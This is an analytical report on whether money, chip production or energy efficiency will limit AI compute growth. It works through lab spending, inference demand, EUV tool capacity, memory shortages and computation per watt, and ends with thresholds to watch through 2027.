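The two leading labs can delay the problem by taking a larger share of the compute that already exists. In Epoch AI's example, where they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

How soon the share reaches 40% and 80% depends a lot on the growth rates.

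| Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years to 40% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.3× | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 3.8 | 7.6 |

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But that average includes the surge in chip sales in 2023. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts the more recent growth in sales of new chips at 2.5-fold a year. If that rate continues, growth in the total will fall towards 2.5-fold too, because chips from earlier years will become a small part of it. The rows with 2.5 are therefore the better guide to the next few years.

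The starting share is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that the two labs had 15 to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. Chips can take months to go from the seller to a working data center, and a longer delay means a smaller world total and a larger share for the labs. In the case where the labs' compute quadruples each year and the world's triples, starting from 15% instead of 20% adds exactly one year to the time before the labs would hold all of it. Google, Meta and xAI will also want more compute. If the five biggest labs together held 45% and each lab's share grew by a third every year, they would hold all the world's compute in less than three years.

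After that, a lab can keep quadrupling its compute every year only if the whole industry does. For the industry's total to quadruple every year, purchases of new compute must also quadruple. If each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, spending has to grow about 3.1-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028, $9.5 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's world economy.

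That is faster than Epoch AI's own "more than doubling", and the data for 2025 are consistent with a rate between the two. Hyperscaler capital expenditure grew about 70% that year, while newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold. That suggests each dollar bought about 60% more compute than the year before. If that improvement continued, spending would need to grow only 2.5-fold a year. But some of the apparent gain probably came from companies moving money from other projects to AI, which they can't keep doing forever.

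Revenue could not keep up with either figure for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic tripled their combined revenue every year from its current annual rate of $108 billion, they would earn about $2.9 trillion in late 2029. At 2.5-fold growth, industry spending that year would exceed $6 trillion. Owners can spread the cost of a data center over several years, but lenders would first have to provide trillions of dollars a year. So even a forecaster who is very optimistic about revenue should expect growth in the leading labs' compute to slow around the end of the decade, unless AI is by then speeding up the whole economy.

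### Whether demand is outrunning supply

In the near term, a shortage of compute makes money easier to raise, because lenders can see customers waiting. In May 2026, Epoch AI examined whether such a shortage was coming. It first estimated how many tokens the newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model that anyone can download. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

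A model answers a request in two steps. It first processes the whole request at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. Then it writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its notes on the conversation from memory. Operators can do arithmetic for one group of users while fetching data for another, so the time for each batch is whichever is longer:

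time = max(arithmetic, memory)

If each request is 8,000 tokens long and each answer is 1,000, a rack of 72 chips serving B users at once needs about 1.5 × B milliseconds for arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds for memory traffic. Memory traffic therefore limits the rack's speed below 869 users, and arithmetic limits it above that. At best, the rack could produce around 670,000 tokens a second.

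Real systems are slower, so Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 test runs from a public collection by SemiAnalysis. This lowered the estimate to about 400,000 output tokens a second per rack, or around 20 billion a second across the 48,000 racks that Nvidia had sold. The total falls to 6 billion for requests of 25,000 tokens, a typical length for a coding agent, and to 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens. Epoch AI projected that this capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year.

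Demand is much harder to measure. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and the estimated total for all providers has been growing at about the same rate. Epoch AI estimated the level of demand by applying the usage of Meta's employees and the reported spending limits of Apple's engineers to every software engineer in the world who uses AI daily. The estimate was 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

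If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity roughly triples every year. The chips could produce 6 billion tokens a second for coding agents. Demand starting at 4 billion would overtake that capacity in less than five months, but demand starting at 200 million would take just over three years. A crunch could therefore have started in 2026 or could still be two or three years away, and this estimate excludes the other 60% of the world's compute.

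The high estimate of demand is also hard to believe. It assumes that about 14 million engineers each spend $300 a day on AI, the most that some at Apple may spend. That would be about $1 trillion over 250 working days, while You and Bye cite an estimate of almost $200 billion a year for the entire generative AI market. Few employers outside the richest technology companies could afford $300 a day for each engineer.

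The growth rate is also hard to interpret, for reasons Epoch AI acknowledges. Token counts combine small, cheap models with large, expensive ones, and nobody outside the companies knows the mix. Prices fell over the same period, so part of the tenfold growth is demand that exists only because tokens got cheaper. Smaller models are also becoming able to do what only large ones could do a year earlier, and a customer who switches to one needs less compute for the same number of tokens.

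Supply has since grown faster than the May projection. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to serve AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while raw compute grew only 2.6-fold. Tenfold growth in demand would still outpace supply, but a shortage would take longer to develop. The study's most useful prediction is that in a shortage, the largest models would get more expensive relative to small ones, because labs would save them for customers with the most valuable work.

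### Whether longer projects slow investment

Epoch AI's 2025 argument about lead times applies even if investors stay optimistic. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors will prefer to increase it in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before paying for the next step. But each step takes longer than the one before.

| A lab's compute investment | What the next step requires | Lead time |
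|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase adds about a year. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and had been increasing it 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the growing delays to push that to about 2035.

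OpenAI has sped up since then. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Investors could use quarterly sales of existing models to judge whether the next data center would pay off, without waiting for the current one to be finished. They could also divide a project into steps much smaller than tenfold. In Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip deal, for instance, lenders expect to release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.

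Epoch AI had noted that its argument might matter less if there were better early evidence of returns or if building could go faster. The argument is stronger at the bottom of the table. OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed well over $300 billion, and at that scale the next step requires new chip factories. A chipmaker has to decide whether to build a factory four or five years before it reaches full output, and three good quarters of AI revenue are weak evidence about sales in 2031.

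### The case that AI investment is a bubble

Skeptics can start from chip depreciation. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and the rest into data centers, which last 7 to 40 years. If all four hyperscalers split their spending this way, their buildings last 20 years, and they spend $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, then what they buy in those two years will lose about $220 billion of value a year. If servers last only three years, as Burry argues, the annual loss is about $400 billion.

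The first figure is larger than the whole generative AI market, and the second is twice as large. Neither includes electricity, interest, profit, or anything bought before 2026. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hyperscalers, because much of their equipment serves advertising and ordinary cloud customers. Even so, the spending makes sense only if AI revenue at least doubles or triples.

Debt makes a shortfall in demand more dangerous. When a company builds with spare cash and demand falls short, its shareholders lose money and it builds less the next year. A data center company with loans to repay may have to sell its chips, which lowers the value of other borrowers' collateral. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that in October Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day and Amazon's dropped about 7%. Investors were partly worried about slower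 growth in Google's search business, so AI spending doesn't fully explain Alphabet's fall. But the fall suggests that investors won't accept vanishing cash flow from a company whose older businesses are weakening.

Suppliers also help finance their own sales, as Broadcom and Google did with their promises to Anthropic's lenders. Critics call this circular financing. Manufacturers have long lent money to their customers, but doing so exposes them to several losses at once. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion just as it lost one of its largest buyers. Some of today's chip orders may also exist only because the seller took on risk that outside lenders refused.

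Finally, the modest productivity gains that economists have measured from AI so far are weaker evidence than they seem. Customers spend nearly $200 billion a year on generative AI, less than 0.2% of the world economy. If they got back three times what they paid, the gain would be about half a percent of the world economy, which is easy to miss in national statistics. The argument will become stronger with time, because an industry with several trillion dollars of revenue would have to produce obvious gains.

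Epoch AI cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that AI investment contributed about one percentage point to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, more than investment in information technology did at the height of the dot-com boom. The estimate counts money spent on building, so it doesn't show whether the buildings will earn that money back.

However, demand for compute appears to exceed supply. Chip rents rose in early 2026, whereas a surplus would have pushed them down. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", in a quarter when the company's capital expenditure fell short of forecasts because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its Azure cloud business grew 48%.

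The argument about depreciation depends mostly on the rental price. Patel saw labs pay $2.40 an hour for H100s that cost their owners about $1.40 an hour. Suppose that $1.20 of that cost pays for the chip and its share of the building over five years. If the owner had to earn that money back in three years, because chips had the short lifetime Burry expects, the cost would rise to $2.20, which would still leave a small profit. But the owner would lose money even over five years if the price fell to $1 an hour, which is what Patel thinks H100s would fetch in 2026 if newer chips were plentiful.

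But high rental prices can't rule out a bubble, because labs bid for chips partly with investors' money. OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, and it used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If investors stopped covering those losses, much of that compute could return to the market and lower rents for everyone. Anthropic's results are better evidence of lasting demand. It pays premium prices for compute and still nearly breaks even, so its customers must be paying nearly the full cost of what they use.

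On balance, money was not what limited new compute in 2026. Buyers wanted more compute than suppliers could deliver, and lenders were willing to finance it. The argument that AI is a bubble is about 2028 and after, when payments on loans and contracts signed in 2026 come due whether or not revenue has grown enough to cover them.

### What to watch until the end of 2027

The thresholds below are rough estimates based on the growth rates and prices above, so a number just over or under one of them shouldn't count as conclusive.

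| Observation | Latest figure | Money is becoming the limit | Money is not the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined quarterly revenue | $27 billion | Under $55 billion in the third quarter of 2027 | Over $80 billion |
| Four hyperscalers' capital expenditure | $720 to $740 billion for 2026 | 2027 guidance under $900 billion | Over $1.2 trillion |
| Rental price of an H100 | Up to $2.40 an hour in early 2026 | Under $1.40 | Over $2 |
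| Interest on chip loans without a supplier's guarantee | 8.5% | Over 11%, or no lenders | Under 8% on larger deals |
| Long-term compute contracts | Labs signing more | A lab cancels and nobody takes its place | Other labs take any spare capacity |

Revenue is the most informative of these because it affects the others. The $55 billion figure is what the labs would earn if their revenue doubled in a year, and the $80 billion figure is what they would earn if it tripled. Forecasters can check progress before the third quarter of 2027, because tripling requires growth of about 32% each quarter and doubling requires 19%. Growth below 19% for two quarters in a row would be a strong sign that the surge from coding agents is fading. If the two labs' revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, You and Bye expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models stop improving at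 that point.

The hyperscalers should start giving spending figures for 2027 in their earnings reports early in the year. The reasons they give will matter as much as the totals. Microsoft lowered its 2026 figure by $5 billion because of late deliveries, which suggests a physical shortage, whereas a cut to protect cash flow would suggest that money was the limit.

H100 rents could fall because demand has weakened or because chipmakers have delivered enough new chips. Only weaker demand would mean that money had become the limit, and it is the more likely cause if lab revenue growth falls at the same time. Rents could also stay high for reasons unrelated to demand for AI, such as expensive memory that raises the price of replacement chips.

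Some cancellations will not count against the forecasts that chips or power will limit scaling first. For example, either side can end Anthropic's contract for xAI's data centers with 90 days' notice (PitchBook, 2026). Anthropic wants cheaper long-term capacity, so it might leave simply because a better data center is ready. The evidence against those forecasts would be much stronger if a lab paid a penalty to get out of a five- or ten-year lease and the landlord then had trouble finding another tenant.

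## How fast chip production can grow

Chip production limits how many chips a lab can install, however much money it has. Chipmakers can increase the supply of AI chips for a while by shifting factory space from other products. After that, they need more factories and more chipmaking machines, and both take years to add.

### From silicon wafer to finished chip

Chip factories, or fabs, print circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. An AI chip needs logic wafers, which become the processors that do the arithmetic, and memory wafers, which become DRAM, the fast working memory that phones and PCs also use. Memory makers stack some of this DRAM into high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then places the processors and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, using a type of packaging called CoWoS. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, ordinary packaging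 can't fit enough connections between the two, and packaging was the major bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. TSMC therefore had to build more packaging capacity, but it could shift some logic capacity from phones to AI. It has little left to shift on its 3-nanometer lines if Chiam and colleagues are right that AI will take 86% of those lines' output in 2027.

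Prices are a poor guide to which part is scarcest. Memory makers raise their prices when supplies are short, but TSMC mostly doesn't, according to Patel, so a shortage at TSMC produces a waiting list instead. Epoch AI found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025 while the share of logic stayed near 13 or 14%, but this doesn't show that only memory was short. When Google asked for more chips in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 or 10% more for 2026. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that SemiAnalysis expected TSMC's most advanced lines to run above 100% of their normal capacity in the second half of 2026, with TSMC moving some steps to other factories.

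### Why factories and tools take years

Fabs take much longer to build than data centers, partly because a fab has to be so clean that its ventilation replaces all the air every three seconds. Patel expects the shortage of cleanroom space to be the main limit on chip production in 2026 and 2027.

Once the buildings are ready, the machines become the limit, above all ASML's EUV tools, which cost $300 to $400 million each. An EUV tool makes light by hitting tiny drops of tin with a laser, then steers it with about 18 nearly perfect mirrors, most of them made by the German company Zeiss. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and training new ones takes a long time. The stages that carry the wafer and the circuit pattern accelerate in opposite directions at nine times the force of gravity, yet successive layers must line up within about 3 nanometers. ASML assembles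 each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and puts it together again, which takes many months.

### How many gigawatts the EUV tools allow

In March 2026 Patel calculated how many AI chips these tools could make. He started with the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which began shipping later that year. A wafer makes one pass through an EUV tool for each of its finest layers.

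| Wafer type | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometer logic | 55,000 | 1.1 million (20 per wafer) |
| 5-nanometer logic and DRAM | 6,000 and 170,000 | About 0.9 million |
| Total | 231,000 | About 2 million |

A tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time:

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 tools per gigawatt

Patel rounds this to 3.5. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV tools. He expected ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a growing number after that, reaching about 100 in 2030, for a total of around 700:

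700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year

This is slightly generous, because tools that arrive during 2030 can't work for the whole year.

By one estimate, the EUV tools needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data center cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data center costs about $50 billion. AI companies could therefore pay twice as much for the tools with little effect on their total costs. If ASML can't make more of them, something other than its customers' budgets is limiting production.

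### Testing the assumptions

The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Gigawatts a year in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| AI gets half of the EUV capacity | 100 |
| 3-nanometer wafers need 25 passes instead of 20 | 175 |
| ASML makes 65 tools in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 a year from 2028 | 215 |
| The same start, but output keeps growing 30% a year to 2030 | 245 |
| Tools handle 100 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 265 |

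AI's share matters most. Patel never expected AI to get all the tools, since phones, PCs and ordinary servers need advanced chips too. But AI's share is already high and rising. Nanos expects AI systems to use more than 60% of the world's DRAM wafers in 2027, up from 12% in 2023. Given that and the forecast for TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, half is a cautious guess for AI's share in 2030, and 100 to 160 gigawatts is a reasonable range before any other changes.

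Patel was too pessimistic about ASML's output. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV tools in 2026, planned to raise that capacity by 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Both increases together would bring capacity to about 110 tools in 2028, a level Patel had not expected until the end of the decade. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that in October the company began looking for ways to go further.

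If ASML kept growing 30% a year, it would make about 185 tools in 2030, nearly twice as many as in the original calculation. But the limit on AI chips would rise by less than a quarter, because most of the tools in use that year will be ones that chipmakers bought earlier.

Faster tools would help more. Patel left out speed improvements to keep the calculation simple, though he said ASML was working to raise the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. Some improvements can go into tools already in factories, so they don't have to wait for new buildings. In October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company's business of upgrading installed machines had grown surprisingly strongly, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). If upgrades and new models made the average tool a third faster, that would add about 65 gigawatts, more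 than even the 30% growth path would add.

Chip design could move the limit in either direction. If a new chip draws twice as much power per unit area of silicon, the chips made from the same number of wafers will draw twice as many gigawatts, but won't necessarily do twice as much computation. Memory makers hope to build DRAM in vertical layers by the end of the decade or soon after, which would produce far more memory from each EUV pass, but they would have to refit their factories first.

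Chipmakers might also avoid EUV by making AI chips on older 7-nanometer lines. Patel thinks this could happen if compute became valuable enough, but he thinks such chips would perform much worse than their raw speed suggests. A large model runs on many chips at once, and smaller, slower chips spend more time passing data to each other. As evidence, he says Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times as well as the older Hopper chips, although their raw speed is only two or three times as high.

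But he also says that Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing, so most of that improvement must have come from design. Nanos credits faster connections between chips, and designers could bring some of those connections to a 7-nanometer chip. The example therefore gives little support to the view that old factories can't help, though Patel is probably right that computation on their chips would cost more and use more power.

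### Why suppliers hold back

Memory makers lost money in 2023, so they didn't build new fabs for several years. Then developers began selling reasoning models, which work through long chains of text and need a lot of memory to keep track of them. Patel says it took about a year for this demand to show up in memory prices and another three to six months for memory makers to start building. Their new fabs won't add much to supply until late 2027 or 2028.

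TSMC has similar worries. Nanos calls its spending much more measured than the hyperscalers', and suggests that people who have lived through earlier booms suspect another bubble. In the March interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited a figure of about $100 billion for TSMC's capital expenditure over three years. The four largest hyperscalers spent that much roughly every six weeks in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC even prefers to give capacity to Amazon's ordinary processors over Amazon's AI chips, because sales of ordinary processors grow more steadily.

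This caution compounds along the supply chain. Patel says Nvidia plans for a little less compute than labs need, and suppliers further back plan for less still, sometimes half. If a lab's order passes through a cloud company, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and each plans for 10% less than its customer wants, ASML will prepare for only about two-thirds of what the lab asked for.

Suppliers have good reason to be cautious about expanding. A cloud company that overestimates demand can correct the mistake within a year or so by not starting new data centers. A memory maker has to commit to a fab two years before it opens, and if demand has fallen by then, the extra output lowers the price of everything else the company sells.

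Firm orders are the best way to persuade suppliers to expand. Nvidia got most of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity by ordering earlier than Google and Amazon and agreeing not to cancel. By March, it had $90 billion in long-term contracts and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. In April, ASML (2026) reported that chipmakers were speeding up their expansion plans, supported by long-term agreements with their customers. Patel suggests that somebody could offer ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten tools two years later, then sell that right to a chipmaker, though he doubts ASML would agree.

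ASML has become much less cautious. In October 2025, ASML (2025) predicted only that its 2026 sales would not fall below those of 2025. A year later, its quarterly sales had grown by more than half, to €11.7 billion, and some customers wanted to order tools for 2029 and 2030. It had also started building a second large campus in Eindhoven. Xinhua reports that Fouquet now expects demand to exceed ASML's planned supply in both 2027 and 2028.

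### What AI takes from phones and PCs

The memory shortage of 2026 shows how AI companies can get more chips before new factories open. They can pay more for memory than phone makers, so memory makers sell it to them. Patel estimated in March that DRAM had gone from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12. At that price, the memory in a 12-gigabyte iPhone would cost roughly $150 instead of $50. Apple can absorb some of the increase or pass it on to customers, but companies that sell cheap phones have lower margins and often no long-term memory contract.

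Patel expected phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027, with cheap and mid-range phones losing the most. His analysts in Asia had already seen Xiaomi and Oppo halve their volumes of these phones.

Cheap phones contain relatively little memory, so making fewer of them frees up less for AI than the number of phones suggests. Memory makers also have to give up three or four gigabytes of phone memory for each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory they make for AI chips.

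Putting ordinary DRAM next to AI chips would avoid that exchange, but it would be far too slow. A stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory sends data along 2,048 connections, each at about 10 billion bits a second, or about 2.5 terabytes a second in total. Ordinary DRAM that took up the same length of the chip's edge would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less, so the processors would spend most of their time waiting for data. Patel says that a lab could already offer a slower service at a much lower price, but customers with valuable work don't want to wait.

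AI chip production can't grow faster than the chip industry for much longer, because AI can only take the remaining phone and PC capacity once. If AI gets 60% of DRAM wafers in 2027, as Nanos expects, taking all the rest would increase its supply by two-thirds. On TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, raising AI's share from 86% to 100% would add only a sixth. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic can't grow faster than the rest of AI forever.

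### How fast shipments are growing

So far, none of this has stopped rapid growth. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first went on sale in large numbers and ChatGPT had just made companies want it.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the slowdown was not statistically significant. The slowdown may also be only a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its Rubin chips by the end of the quarter that closed in July, so the first quarters with Rubin sales will be a much better test of whether growth has slowed.

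Google's chips are already arriving faster. Broadcom, which supplies its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their total computing power grew even more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer models were more powerful. That is about a tenth of all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Shipments jumped even though TSMC had refused to give Google much extra capacity for 2026, which suggests that Google had ordered most of these chips earlier. So shipments can grow quickly even when a shortage stops a company from changing its plans.

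It will be hard to keep up this pace until 2030. Four more years of 2.5-fold growth would multiply quarterly sales by 39. Going from 25 gigawatts of chips in 2026 to 200 in 2030 would account for a factor of eight. Computation per watt would have to improve almost fivefold, or about 50% a year, to make up the rest. If AI got only half of the EUV capacity, computation per watt would have to improve nearly tenfold.

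### Whether high prices will bring more supply

Economists would expect high profits to draw in enough new supply to end the shortage, and suppliers have started to respond. ASML raised its plans twice in 2026. Micron bought a factory in Taiwan that had been making older kinds of chips. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* estimates demand for the most advanced wafers at 110 to 120% of capacity, and argues that Samsung and Intel can take some of the orders TSMC can't fill. If the gap is that small, a modest expansion could close it, at least until demand grows again.

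Samsung and Intel also buy their EUV tools from ASML, so they can relieve a shortage of factory space at TSMC but not a shortage of tools. Any extra tools would come late. If ASML made 140 in 2028 instead of 110, the additional 30 would support fewer than nine gigawatts of chips a year, and chipmakers would get little use out of them before 2029.

China is unlikely to fill the gap by then. Patel thinks it may have its own working EUV tools by 2030, but not many, because ASML took five to seven years to go from working tools to mass production.

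High prices will therefore probably bring more supply, but too late to end the shortage before 2028. Whether EUV tools become the limit after that depends on how much money AI companies have. Under ASML's current plans, chipmakers would have about 535 tools at the end of 2028. Half of them could make about 76 gigawatts of AI chips in 2029. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, data centers for those chips would cost $2.9 trillion. To reach that, spending would have to grow 70% a year from $1 trillion in 2027, about as fast as hyperscaler capital expenditure has grown recently.

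If spending grows more slowly than that, AI companies will run short of money before they run short of ASML's EUV tools. If AI got a larger share of the tools, or the tools became faster, spending would have to grow even faster for tools to be the limit. Patel expects EUV tools to be the limit because he takes the industry's ambitions seriously. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, Anthropic and Google may each need as much, and Elon Musk wants to add 100 gigawatts a year in space. Together that is more than 250 gigawatts a year, and Patel calculates that the tools could support 200. But 200 gigawatts a year would cost $7.6 trillion a year, so his forecast depends on AI revenue growing enormously as well as on ASML growing slowly.

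### What to watch until the end of 2027

These thresholds are as rough as the ones for money.

| Observation | Latest figure | Chips remain the limit | Chips are no longer the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's planned EUV output for 2028 | About 110 tools, possibly more | 110 or fewer, with orders still running ahead of supply | Over 140, or customers delaying orders |
| TSMC's capital spending | About $40 billion in 2025 | 2027 budget less than 25% above 2026 | More than 50% above 2026 |
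| DRAM contract prices | About $12 a gigabyte in March 2026 | Still rising in late 2027 | Down by a third or more |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Under 2-fold once Rubin sales are included | Over 3-fold |
| Finished chips waiting for powered buildings | Microsoft reported some in late 2025 | Powered buildings stand empty | Several hyperscalers report idle chips two quarters in a row |

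The most useful date to watch is June 10, 2027, when ASML plans to update investors on its long-term outlook. A plan for well over 140 EUV tools in 2028 would undermine the forecast that EUV will limit AI scaling by 2028 or 2029. TSMC's budget is more useful for judging supply in 2029 and 2030, because a fab TSMC starts building in 2027 won't produce much before then.

Memory prices need more careful interpretation, because they could fall in late 2027 from either rising supply or falling demand. If new fabs are opening, memory makers will ship more gigabytes at the lower price, which would mean that chip supply was catching up. If AI companies are cutting their orders, shipments will stall and H100 rental prices will probably fall too, which would mean that money had become the limit.

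Idle chips would be the clearest evidence against a chip shortage, provided they were the latest models and more than one company had them. If a single company had a few months of unused stock, the reason might only be that a building opened late. If several hyperscalers kept new Rubin chips in storage for half a year, the limit would be powered buildings, and Musk would have been right about the limit but early.

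## Computation per watt

The power a company needs to run its chips depends on computation per watt, the number of operations per second that a chip or data center delivers for each watt it draws. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while its data center capacity in gigawatts tripled each year. Its computation per watt therefore improved by about a third each year. If it had doubled each year, OpenAI would have needed only twice as much power each year for the same growth in compute.

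### Where the gains come from

A chip uses much of its energy switching transistors on and off. The energy for each switch is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage²

Capacitance measures how much charge a circuit holds at a given voltage, and smaller transistors have less of it. Lowering the voltage saves even more energy, because halving it cuts the energy to a quarter. But transistors become unreliable if the voltage is too low, and since the mid-2000s designers have struggled to lower it much further. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, reports that the efficiency of computing hardware grew 55% a year between 1950 and 2000 but has grown only about 30% a year since.

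Designers can also use numbers with fewer bits. An 8-bit number takes half as much memory as a 16-bit one and needs simpler circuits, so in theory a chip can do twice as many operations per watt. Developers don't always get the full doubling, because the extra rounding can make training worse.

Moving data takes energy too, and a chip keeps drawing power while it waits for data. Faster memory and faster links between chips reduce this waste.

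Data centers have less energy left to save through better cooling. Across the industry, the ratio of a data center's total energy use to its IT equipment's energy use fell from 2.2 to 1.55 between 2010 and 2022, and Google's average is now 1.1. Even if Google used no energy for cooling and lost none in its electrical equipment, it would cut its data centers' energy use by only about 9%.

Software has more room to improve, since most large training runs use only 30 to 40% of their chips' peak speed. Better programs would get more work out of the same chips with little effect on peak power. But no program can use more than 100%, which limits the gain to a factor of about 2.5, and EPRI found no clear upward trend in this percentage so far.

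### What a whole data center gets

A chip's rated computation per watt is its peak speed divided by its own power limit, so it leaves out the power used by the rest of the data center. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta chose what to put in a 150-megawatt data center.

| | H100 | GB200 at full power | GB200 at reduced power |
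|---|---|---|---|
| Power limit per chip | 700 watts | 1,200 watts | 960 watts |
| Chips that fit | 108,000 | 74,000 | 86,000 |
| Training speed per chip (H100 = 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Training speed of the whole cluster | 1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Nvidia's B200, a close relative of the GB200, is rated to do 62% more computation per watt than the H100. Meta expected about the same gain for the whole data center with its GB200s at full power, and a larger gain if it slowed them down a little. Lowering each chip's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts cuts its power use by a sixth but its speed by only 5%, and the saved power can run more chips.

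These are planning figures that rely partly on simulations. After installing about 83,000 chips, Meta measured their power use and found that it could raise the limit to 1,020 watts, which would increase speed by another 2 to 3%.

The measurements also showed where power is wasted. Meta couldn't spread its equipment evenly across the electrical system, so it couldn't use 5 to 10% of the power. Training also makes power use swing sharply, because thousands of chips stop calculating at the same moment to exchange results. Swings that large can damage equipment or disturb the grid, so Meta's software keeps the load steady by running dummy calculations during these pauses. These draw up to 800 watts per chip and contribute nothing to the model.

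### Why the measured trends differ

Epoch AI's 2024 report assumed that computation per watt would grow 1.28-fold a year. Other estimates range from slightly below to well above that rate.

| What improved | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Broad set of 47 machine-learning GPUs | 2010 to 2023 | 1.26× |
| H100 to B200, by rating | 2022 to 2024 | 1.27× |
| OpenAI's data centers | 2024 to 2025 | About 1.33× |
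| H100 to GB200 in Meta's plan | About two years | About 1.38× |
| Nine leading AI chips | Since 2019 | 1.40× |
| Google's TPU v5e to v6, by rating | 2023 to 2024 | About 1.6× |

The choice of chips explains some of this. The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which covers many ordinary GPUs. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers only the chips that AI developers use most. Those chips are more relevant to frontier training, but the sample has only nine of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60% a year. Comparisons between two chip generations also depend heavily on their release dates. The TPU figure is high partly because Google released v6 only 13 months after v5e.

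The number format matters even more. Epoch AI's broad trend is based on 32-bit speeds, while the 40% trend is based on 16-bit speeds. An H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per second per watt and twice as many 8-bit operations, so a trend that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit partway would include an extra doubling.

Chips' performance in different number formats has diverged in newer models. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* lists Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra of 2025 as only about 20% faster than the H200 of 2024 on ordinary 32-bit numbers. Blackwell Ultra can draw up to 1,400 watts, twice as much as the H200, so by this measure it is 40% less efficient. Nvidia used the silicon for low-precision arithmetic instead, which is what AI developers want. The database now covers more than 180 chips, but its speeds come from manufacturers' datasheets, so it can't show how much of that speed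 a real training run gets.

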